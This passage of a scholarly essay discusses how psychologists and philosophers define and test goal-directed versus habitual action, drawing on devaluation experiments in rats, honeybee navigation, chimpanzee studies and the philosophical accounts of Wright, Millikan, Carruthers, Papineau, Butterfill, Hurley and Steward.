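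It would also help to change values in both directions, which is called symmetrical revaluation. Suppose people learn to press when a picture signals a valuable coin and to hold back when it signals a worthless one. The experimenters then make one valuable coin worthless and one worthless coin valuable. Habits should make people keep pressing for the coin that lost its value and keep holding back from the one that gained it. Boredom, or still wanting the coin that lost its value, could explain the pressing but not the holding back. Outdated beliefs about the coins could explain both errors, however, so the experimenters would still have to check what people believed when they chose.

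### Reporting value and contingency separately

*Fractionating the all-or-nothing definition of goal-directed and habitual decision-making* (2020) argues that researchers should interpret each test by the process it examines. Most studies change either the outcome's value or its contingency on the action, then call the behaviour as a whole goal-directed or habitual. Reporting sensitivity to value and sensitivity to contingency separately would show which of them the researchers had tested.

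The evidence that sensitivity to an outcome's value can be separated from sensitivity to contingency comes mainly from rodents. Some lesions in rats separate the two, and healthy adolescent rats adjusted to devaluation but not to a loss of contingency. Some rats previously exposed to cocaine showed normal sensitivity to the value of food and greater sensitivity to contingency. A person with an addiction might likewise be very good at finding new ways to get a drug, even if its current value to them has little effect on what they do. Calling their drug seeking simply habitual would miss how well it adapts to circumstances.

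The result of a devaluation test can also depend on how the outcome was devalued. Rats with damaged dopamine connections in the prelimbic cortex did not adjust their behavior after eating their fill of a food in one study, but they did in another study that paired the food with illness. A single score for sensitivity to value would hide this difference, so researchers should also report how the outcome lost its value.

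Watson and colleagues recommend measuring how strongly behaviour depends on value, instead of classifying it as either goal-directed or habitual, and looking for positive signs of habit, such as speed and a fixed sequence of movements. This would avoid treating a statistically insignificant effect of devaluation as proof of a habit. But skilled actions are also fast and regular, and a pianist may play a rapid scale to achieve a goal. These signs are therefore useful only alongside tests of what the action depends on.

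Neither proposal requires changing the definition of goal-directed action. But separate scores would not measure the belief and desire criteria directly because, as with the brain-damaged rats, the two sensitivities do not match the two criteria exactly. People who still want an outcome can look insensitive to its value.

An action is goal-directed in relation to a particular outcome. Someone who eats stale popcorn to complete a trip to the cinema is not eating it for a pleasant taste, and a test that spoils the taste correctly detects this. To show that the eating is a habit, researchers would also have to show that it does not depend on the value of the trip. A failed devaluation test can therefore show that an action is not directed at the devalued outcome without giving any reason to think that the action has no goal.

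Habits are difficult to detect in people even with a contingency test. In *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) report that the usual form of the test did not detect habits. If people can suppress a habit when they have time to think, they may appear sensitive to both value and contingency even after long training.

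## Does the criterion draw the line in the right place?

Some philosophers think the criterion demands too much, because it excludes creatures that seem to pursue ends without any belief about what their actions cause. Others think it demands too little, because a rat could meet it without any idea of why it acts as it does. Part of this disagreement is about what "goal-directed" means. Two people could agree about everything that goes on inside a bee and still disagree about whether its flight is goal-directed, and no experiment could settle that. But an experiment could help if they made different predictions about how the bee would behave when someone changed what its flight achieves or how much the nectar is worth to it.

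### Persistence, flexibility and function

On the loosest definitions, a system pursues an end if it keeps going until it gets there and finds another way when something blocks it. In *Two Kinds of Purposive Action*, Butterfill (2001) cites Charles Taylor and Bennett for a standard version, on which behaviour is purposive if having the goal could lead to any of several actions and normally leads to the one that best serves the goal.

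A heat-seeking missile seems to meet this definition. If its sensor registers a hot engine 10 degrees to the left, it steers left until the engine is straight ahead. It turns when the pilot swerves, and it can reach the aircraft by many routes. But nothing in a simple missile represents that turning left will cause a collision, or how much a collision is worth. If the war ended while the missile was in the air, it would keep following the aircraft. Its turning is not learned either, so it would fail the criterion at the first step. People who disagree about whether the missile is goal-directed can still agree about how it works, so their dispute is only about how to use the term.

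Bennett uses a thermostat as his example of a very simple guided system in *Folk-Psychological Explanations*. The thermostat "wants" the room to be warmer, "thinks" that closing a switch will warm it, and closes the switch. The quotation marks are needed because, if someone rewired the system so that closing the switch cooled the room, the thermostat would keep the switch closed as the room got colder. Hershberger's chicks likewise kept chasing food that their own steps drove away.

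Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, require more than persistence. A goal must trigger the action, the system must compensate for disturbances, and the action must end in a way that makes sense in relation to the goal. The system might recognise success and move on, keep trying, or give up. A simple missile runs out of fuel rather than giving up. A rat does give up when pressing stops producing food, but so would a rat pressing out of habit, because unrewarded presses weaken the habit.

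Other definitions appeal to why the behaviour occurs. Koons (1998) treats the philosophers Larry Wright, Ruth Millikan and Andrew Woodfield as representatives of three competing accounts. According to Wright, a behaviour occurs for the sake of an end if it tends to bring the end about and occurs because it tends to do so. The missile's turns qualify because its designers chose a steering system whose turns tend to end in a hit. A rat's habitual lever pressing also qualifies, since pressing tends to bring pellets and the rat presses because earlier presses brought them. Wright's definition therefore does not separate habitual from goal-directed lever pressing, which is the distinction psychologists most want to make.

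Wright's definition may also exclude too much. *Wright on teleological descriptions of goal-directed behavior* (1983) objects that it can't account for some behaviour aimed at impossible goals. Someone who spends years trying to build a perpetual motion machine does nothing that tends to produce one. The belief criterion covers this case, because the inventor only has to believe that the work will succeed.

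On Millikan's account, as Butterfill explains it, a behaviour's function is whatever earlier instances of it achieved that explains why it still occurs. This provides a standard for mistakes, which persistence alone does not. If a pilot drops a burning flare and a missile hits it, the missile's movements fit both a failure to hit an aircraft and a success in hitting something hot. The hit counts as a failure because the missile's function is to hit aircraft.

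However, knowing an act's function is not enough to know what produced it. The ants' removal of corpses has the function of keeping the nest clean, but oleic acid triggers it. Millikan does not deny that beliefs and desires cause human actions. She holds that functions determine what those beliefs are about, so a defender of the criterion could accept her account of content and still ask whether a belief with that content produced the act.

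Woodfield's account is closer to the criterion than the other two. Roughly, he holds that purposive behaviour occurs because the agent believes that it will contribute to an end and wants that end. The accounts give these verdicts on the missile and on a bee flying to flowers:

| What makes behaviour goal-directed | Homing missile | Foraging bee |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence and flexibility | Yes | Yes |
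| Wright: it occurs because it tends to bring about the end | Yes, by way of its designers | Yes, by way of natural selection |
| Millikan: its history gives it the function of reaching the end | Yes, if its designers' purposes count | Yes |
| Woodfield: the agent wants the end and believes the behaviour will contribute to it | No, except by analogy | Depends on whether bees have beliefs and desires |
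| The belief and desire criteria | No | Depends on what produces the flight |

### Whether a bee needs a causal belief

In *On Being Simple Minded*, Carruthers accepts that Dickinson's rats reason about means and ends, but denies that such reasoning has to be about causes. A bird returning to a store of seeds represents where the seeds are and flies there, without needing to think that flying in that direction will cause it to arrive. Similarly, he says, a person who wants a beer and remembers that there is one in the fridge just starts walking to the kitchen.

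His main example is the honeybee. A forager that has found food returns to the dark hive and dances in a figure of eight. The angle between the middle of the figure and the vertical indicates the direction of the food relative to the sun, and the number of waggles indicates the distance. At midday in the northern hemisphere, a dance angled 30 degrees to the right of vertical means 30 degrees west of south. Suppose a bee learns that there is nectar 200 metres north of the hive. The same information can lead it to fly in opposite directions: north if it is at the hive and wants nectar, or south if it is at the nectar and wants to go home.

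Bees also seem to weigh distance against value, since they ignore dances for rich food that is too far away. In an experiment that Carruthers describes, one group of bees fed on sugar solution from a boat in the middle of a lake and another from a dish on the shore. When the experimenters made both solutions much richer, both groups danced, but none of the bees that watched flew out over the lake. As the experimenters moved the boat closer to the far shore, more and more bees flew to it.

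Carruthers contrasts the bee's behaviour with that of an Australian wasp that builds a tower over her burrow and then hangs a bell-shaped cover from it. If someone buries the tower after she has started on the bell, she keeps building it, and it ends up half on the ground, where it is useless. A fixed sequence of movements, each with its own stopping rule, would explain this without any beliefs or desires. He argues that fixed routines explain the bee's behaviour poorly, because a separate routine for each kind of flight would have to repeat the same calculations of direction and distance.

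Carruthers therefore keeps the desire criterion in some form but replaces the causal belief with a belief about location. He takes Dickinson and his colleagues to hold that only animals that meet their criterion have minds. The bee is a good reason to reject that claim, but a weaker reason to change the definition of goal-directed action. Hershberger's chicks knew where the food was and wanted it, so they kept approaching it, which drove it away. An animal that knows where something is and tends to approach what it wants will behave sensibly only when approaching works.

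The person who wants a beer, by contrast, would soon try something else if the fridge rolled away at every step towards it. Their walking depends on what it achieves even if they never think about causes, and the functional definition of belief requires no explicit thought. An experimenter could test whether bees are like this, without settling what "belief" means, by making a feeder retreat when a bee flew towards it and come closer when the bee flew away. If the bee learned to fly away to get sugar, and stopped doing so when it had no use for sugar, it would be hard to deny that its flight met both conditions.

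### Drives and dispositions

The philosopher David Papineau makes the belief criterion much easier to meet. In *Human Minds*, he argues that even simple animals represent causal facts once they have drives, which are states such as hunger whose biological purpose is to get the animal to obtain some outcome. Suppose a hungry fish is disposed to behave in a certain way in certain conditions because its ancestors got food that way. The disposition serves its purpose only if the behaviour produces food in those conditions. Papineau concludes that the disposition represents this fact, and that it combines with the fish's hunger and perceptions to produce a rudimentary practical inference. He thinks the same is true of dispositions that an animal acquires through reward.

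An animal that stores all its causal information in this way can make only limited use of it. Papineau imagines a primate that shakes apple trees when it is hungry and throws apples at predators when threatened. Suppose a predator appears when there are no apples on the ground. The animal has the information that shaking produces apples and that throwing apples drives predators away, but it does not shake the tree, because only hunger triggers the shaking. It would do better if it had also come to want apples for their own sake. If a predator triggered that desire, and the desire triggered shaking, the animal would shake the tree.

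Papineau uses the same idea to explain why thirst made Dickinson and Dawson's rats favour the action that had earned sugar solution only after they had drunk the solution while thirsty. On his account, drinking the solution when hungry gives the rats a desire for it, and satisfying that desire strengthens the action that produced the solution. When they later drink it while thirsty, thirst comes to trigger the desire, which triggers the action. The rats link thirst to the action by combining these two dispositions, and he sees no need for sentence-like representations to explain this.

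A defender of the criterion can accept that the fish's disposition is a representation but deny that it is the kind the criterion requires. If a hungry animal presses a lever only because hunger and the sight of the lever trigger the movement, making one particular food disgusting will not change its pressing until it meets that food again. The information in such a disposition affects behavior only through the drive. If we called it a causal representation, many habits would also involve one, and psychologists would need another term for information that an animal can combine with an outcome's new value.

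Something similar may happen when quails learn by watching. Akins and Zentall found in 1998 that Japanese quails copied another quail's pecking or stepping on a treadle only if they had seen it get food for doing so. Dorrance and Zentall found in 2001 that the birds also had to be hungry while they watched. Birds that were hungry only later, when they had access to the treadle themselves, did not copy. A bird that had learned that pecking brings food should have been able to use that knowledge whenever it was hungry. Papineau suggests that the sight of another bird eating may have rewarded a tendency to copy it, though he grants that hungry birds may simply have been more attentive.

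Evidence can help with the other question, whether Papineau is right about rats. On his account, a rat learns what an action produces because it wants the product, which then acts as a reward. But in the experiment by Polack and colleagues, rats produced a sound that they had no obvious reason to want, and they avoided producing it after it had become a sign of something unpleasant. The sound may have been mildly interesting at first, but losing interest in it would only have removed a reason to act, and the rats behaved as if they had a reason not to act. They seem to have learned what the action led to, whether or not they wanted it. This counts against Papineau's mechanism as a complete explanation, but not against his view that causal knowledge need not resemble a sentence, since an associative link from the action to the sound would be enough.

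### Skilled and habitual acts

People often act in ways that look purposive without weighing the outcomes. A cook stirs soup while talking to a friend. A driver stops at every red light on the way home and hardly remembers the journey. In Butterfill's example, someone sees the last bus about to leave and starts to run. They may not know whether they are trying to reach the stop in time or hoping that the driver will see them and wait. If these acts are goal-directed, the desire criterion seems to require too much thought at the moment of acting.

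The criterion, however, requires only that the act depend on what the agent believes and wants, not that the agent consciously weigh these. If the runner stops at once on noticing that it is the wrong bus, the running depended on how much they wanted to catch that bus. We could even find out which belief the running depended on. Suppose the runner can see that they cannot reach the stop in time and that the driver cannot see them. Someone who was running to be seen would now have no reason to continue, whether or not they could have told us this beforehand.

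Whether a longer activity counts as goal-directed can depend on how we divide it up. If the cook hears that the guests have cancelled and puts down the spoon, the stirring as a whole depended on the value of the soup. If the cook stirs a few more times first, those last strokes may have been habitual. The driver will take another route after hearing that a road has closed, but may turn at a familiar corner without checking where it leads. As in the hierarchical account of Balleine and Dezfouli, an activity can be goal-directed while some of the movements within it are not.

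Some acts that we ordinarily describe as purposive still do not meet the criterion. Suppose a woman locks her front door every morning without thinking, and would do so even on the day after the movers had emptied the house. We would naturally say that she locks the door to keep burglars out, but this explains how she acquired the habit and why it is usually useful more than it explains why she turns the key today. If everyone agrees that she would lock an empty house, the only remaining question is whether "in order to" can refer to the purpose that a habit once had.

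### Acting because an action seems reasonable

Butterfill raises the opposite worry by distinguishing two kinds of purposive action. Some actions occur because they are in fact reasonable ways of achieving a purpose, and others because the agent takes them to be reasonable. He places the rat's lever pressing in the first group. The rat cares about getting sugar but not about whether pressing is a sensible way to get it, whereas people sometimes care about both.

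To show the difference, Butterfill imagines that Ashwin buys Sarah lilies to cheer her up. She likes lilies, and she also appreciates being given flowers of any kind. Both facts favour buying the lilies, so what makes one of them Ashwin's reason? Philosophers like Millikan would answer by looking at the function of the purchase, asking which fact normally explains why such purchases succeed. Others would look at what is in Ashwin's mind. Butterfill thinks each approach is right about one kind of action. He also argues that for Sarah's liking lilies to be Ashwin's reason in the more demanding sense, Ashwin must not only act on the belief that she likes them but also see this fact as favouring the purchase.

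Butterfill's main evidence that people do more than rats is a case of irrationality. Tom wants to impress his passenger, Ayesha, and overtakes recklessly although he knows bad driving won't impress her. Butterfill insists that Tom acts on purpose, since otherwise he would be merely out of control. But overtaking is not suited to impressing Ayesha, so we can't explain it by the conditions in which such actions normally succeed. To see what is wrong with it, we have to appeal to Tom's own view of what he has reason to do.

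The example also suggests that the criterion may demand too much. Tom does not believe that overtaking will impress Ayesha, so his action fails the belief criterion for that outcome. A defender could say that part of Tom does expect her to be impressed, even if he would not admit it, or that he wants something else, such as the thrill. Either explanation would need its own evidence. Alternatively, the defender could accept that people sometimes act for an end by means they think hopeless, and that the criterion does not cover such acts. This last option seems the most honest, and it makes little difference to research on animals, where nobody has a way to identify such acts.

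Butterfill's argument that the rat acts purposively needs correcting. He says that associations cannot explain why a rat with a new aversion to sugar keeps pressing the lever until it tastes the sugar again, but a stimulus-response habit would produce the same behaviour. Better evidence of purposive action is that rats press less in extinction once they have tasted the sugar again away from the lever.

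With that correction, a defender of the criterion can accept Butterfill's distinction as one between kinds of goal-directed action. Butterfill does not deny that the rat acts for an outcome. He adds the condition that an agent be aware of its reasons as reasons, which matters if we want to know whether the agent can justify or criticise what it does. Heyes and Dickinson need only the weaker claim that the rat's belief and desire both produce its action and make it rational.

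### Belief and language

Davidson argued that creatures without language have no beliefs, which is an objection to the word "belief" in the criterion. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Minds* explains, he used the example of surprise to argue that believers need the concept of belief. Someone who believes there is a coin in their pocket will be surprised to find the pocket empty. Davidson thought that being surprised means realising that an earlier belief was false, which requires the concept of belief. He argued more speculatively that a creature can grasp the difference between its beliefs and the facts only by comparing its beliefs with those of others, and that this requires language.

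Carruthers replied in 2008 that surprise does not require thoughts about beliefs. A mechanism could detect a conflict between "there is a coin in my pocket" and "there is no coin in my pocket", and respond by widening the eyes and directing attention to the pocket. It would compare what the person believes with what they now perceive, without representing that they believe anything. The prediction error in theories of habit learning is a similar comparison and requires no thoughts about expectations.

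Davidson also doubted that we can say what a creature without speech believes. A dog barking up a tree might believe that the cat is in the tree, or that the small furry thing is in the tallest object in the yard. Devaluation tests can narrow the options, as they can for a rat's goals, but not to a single English sentence. Carruthers thinks a belief doesn't need to match one, since Einstein may have had thoughts that nobody else could share.

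If Davidson is right, researchers need another name for the state in a rat that connects pressing with sugar, and they can no longer claim all of what Heyes and Dickinson hoped to show. But their predictions about what the rat will do stay the same. For anyone who accepts the functional definition, the dispute is largely about what "belief" means.

### Chimpanzees and reasons confined to one context

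Caroline Arruda, a philosopher, and Daniel Povinelli, a comparative psychologist, think it is harder than it looks to show that chimpanzees are intentional agents. Many philosophers hold that an agent must be able to consider its reasons and treat them as its own, and Arruda and Povinelli doubt that chimpanzees can do this. They still conclude that chimpanzees are agents, because they think people don't do this in most of their actions either. A person stirring soup acts for a reason without thinking about it, and a chimpanzee might do the same. On their account, an animal is capable of goal-directed behaviour if it can prefer some ends to others, respond to relevant facts and direct its body towards an end.

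They illustrate this with a chimpanzee called Megan, who received a slice of banana each time she lifted a 7-kilogram box onto a low platform. After four trials, the experimenters switched to a box that looked the same but weighed only 1.5 kilograms. Megan lifted it much too high at first, then adjusted over the next few trials. Arruda and Povinelli take her mistake to show that she was aiming to lift the box and expected the lift to go as before.

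This is good evidence that Megan expected a heavy box, but poor evidence that she lifted it to get banana. She would also have used too much force if lifting had become a habit. To test the criterion, the experimenters would have to let her eat her fill of bananas, or start giving her banana for leaving the box alone, and see whether she still lifted it.

Povinelli's work with tools shows how narrow a chimpanzee's knowledge can be. Megan and other experienced chimpanzees could pull in a banana with a hooked stick. They also had a stick with a springy hook that bent uselessly. When both sticks lay in position beside the food, the chimpanzees learned to abandon the springy one. But when they had to choose a stick and carry it to the food, they were willing to take the springy one, even if it bent in their hands as they picked it up.

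Hurley argues that such limits do not prevent an animal from having reasons of its own. A monkey might work out from two fights that one animal outranks another, but be unable to draw the same kind of inference about which tree has more fruit. Within the social context, it can still use different means to one end and the same means to different ends. Hurley therefore rejects the requirement for general concepts that others would add to the belief criterion. Arruda and Povinelli object that her view would deny agency to the chimpanzees that failed with the springy hook, because those chimpanzees could not transfer a reason from one situation to another. But Hurley treats wide transfer as a mark of full concepts, not of agency. She agrees that a reason must generalise to some extent, so their objection still raises the question of how small a context can be.

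Her best example is a chimpanzee called Sheba. Sarah Boysen offered Sheba two dishes of sweets, and whichever dish Sheba pointed to went to another chimpanzee. Sheba kept pointing to the dish with more sweets, so she kept getting fewer. When Boysen replaced the sweets with numerals, which Sheba already understood, Sheba immediately began to choose the smaller number and so got the larger amount. When the sweets came back, she returned to pointing at the larger pile.

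Pointing at sweets was like the pigeon's pecking on an omission schedule, while pointing at numerals seemed to depend on what it achieved. If so, the same gesture by one chimpanzee can be goal-directed in one context and not in another. Sheba may instead have understood the rule throughout but been unable to resist the sweets. Hurley finds this less likely because of a later test in which the animals chose between a dish of sweets and a numeral. Three of the five chimpanzees did as well as they had with two numerals, although sweets should have been especially hard to resist next to a mere symbol. The other two performed at chance. Even if Sheba knew the rule, her knowledge did not control her pointing at the sweets, so the pointing would still fail the belief criterion.

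Hurley also requires that an animal be capable of making mistakes if it is to act for reasons, and flexible control is not enough for this. A thermostat can reach different temperatures through different outputs, but nothing about its behaviour determines whether it is making a mistake in pursuing one target or simply pursuing another. Hurley thinks that more complex control, together with an evolutionary history that gives the animal's behaviour a function, can make mistakes possible.

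A defender can reply that the belief criterion already allows for mistaken beliefs. In an extinction test, a rat that presses a lever that no longer delivers pellets is acting on outdated information. If the rat would press less after pellets had lost their value, we have reason to say that it is failing to get pellets rather than succeeding at something else. This is evidence about what the rat's state represents, but it doesn't explain what makes the state represent pellets. As Hurley points out, philosophers have not settled that question for people either.

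### Agents without beliefs

Steward's (2009) conception of agency in *Animal Agency* does not require beliefs. An agent must be able to move its body, have some form of subjective point of view, and have simple mental states such as wanting, perceiving and trying. It must also settle how some of its own movements go, meaning that earlier events do not fix every detail of them. A cockerel may have an instinct to look for food or shade, but it determines exactly where and when it crosses the farmyard.

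Steward supports this with evidence about how people think. Experimenters showed year-old infants a film of a small circle jumping over an obstacle to reach a large circle until the infants were used to it, and then removed the obstacle. The infants looked longer if the small circle still jumped than if it moved straight ahead, apparently because they expected it to take the direct route. Other research suggests that children do not begin to understand beliefs until well into their second year. Steward concludes that the idea of an agent is more basic than the idea of a believer, and that we can apply it to animals even if Davidson is right that they have no beliefs.

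The infants' expectations are evidence only about our concept of agency, not about what moves animals, since a circle on a screen has no desires. Steward accepts that appearances can mislead. Under a microscope, a single-celled paramecium may seem to be trying to get somewhere, but once we learn that a few simple equations describe its movement, we have no reason to think that it settles anything. She suspects that the movement of more complex animals will not turn out to be so simple to describe, but does not claim to have proved this.

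Her conception is broader than the criterion because it doesn't require a causal belief, but narrower because it requires a point of view and some freedom from earlier causes. A devaluation or contingency test could not detect whether an animal meets either of these added requirements. For example, a rat might press less for devalued pellets whether or not earlier events had fixed each movement of its paw.

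Steward asks what kind of creature can act, while Heyes and Dickinson ask what produced a particular act. The pigeon whose pecking cancels its meals may well be an agent in Steward's sense even if it doesn't peck in order to get food, since it wants food, sees the signal and controls its own approach.
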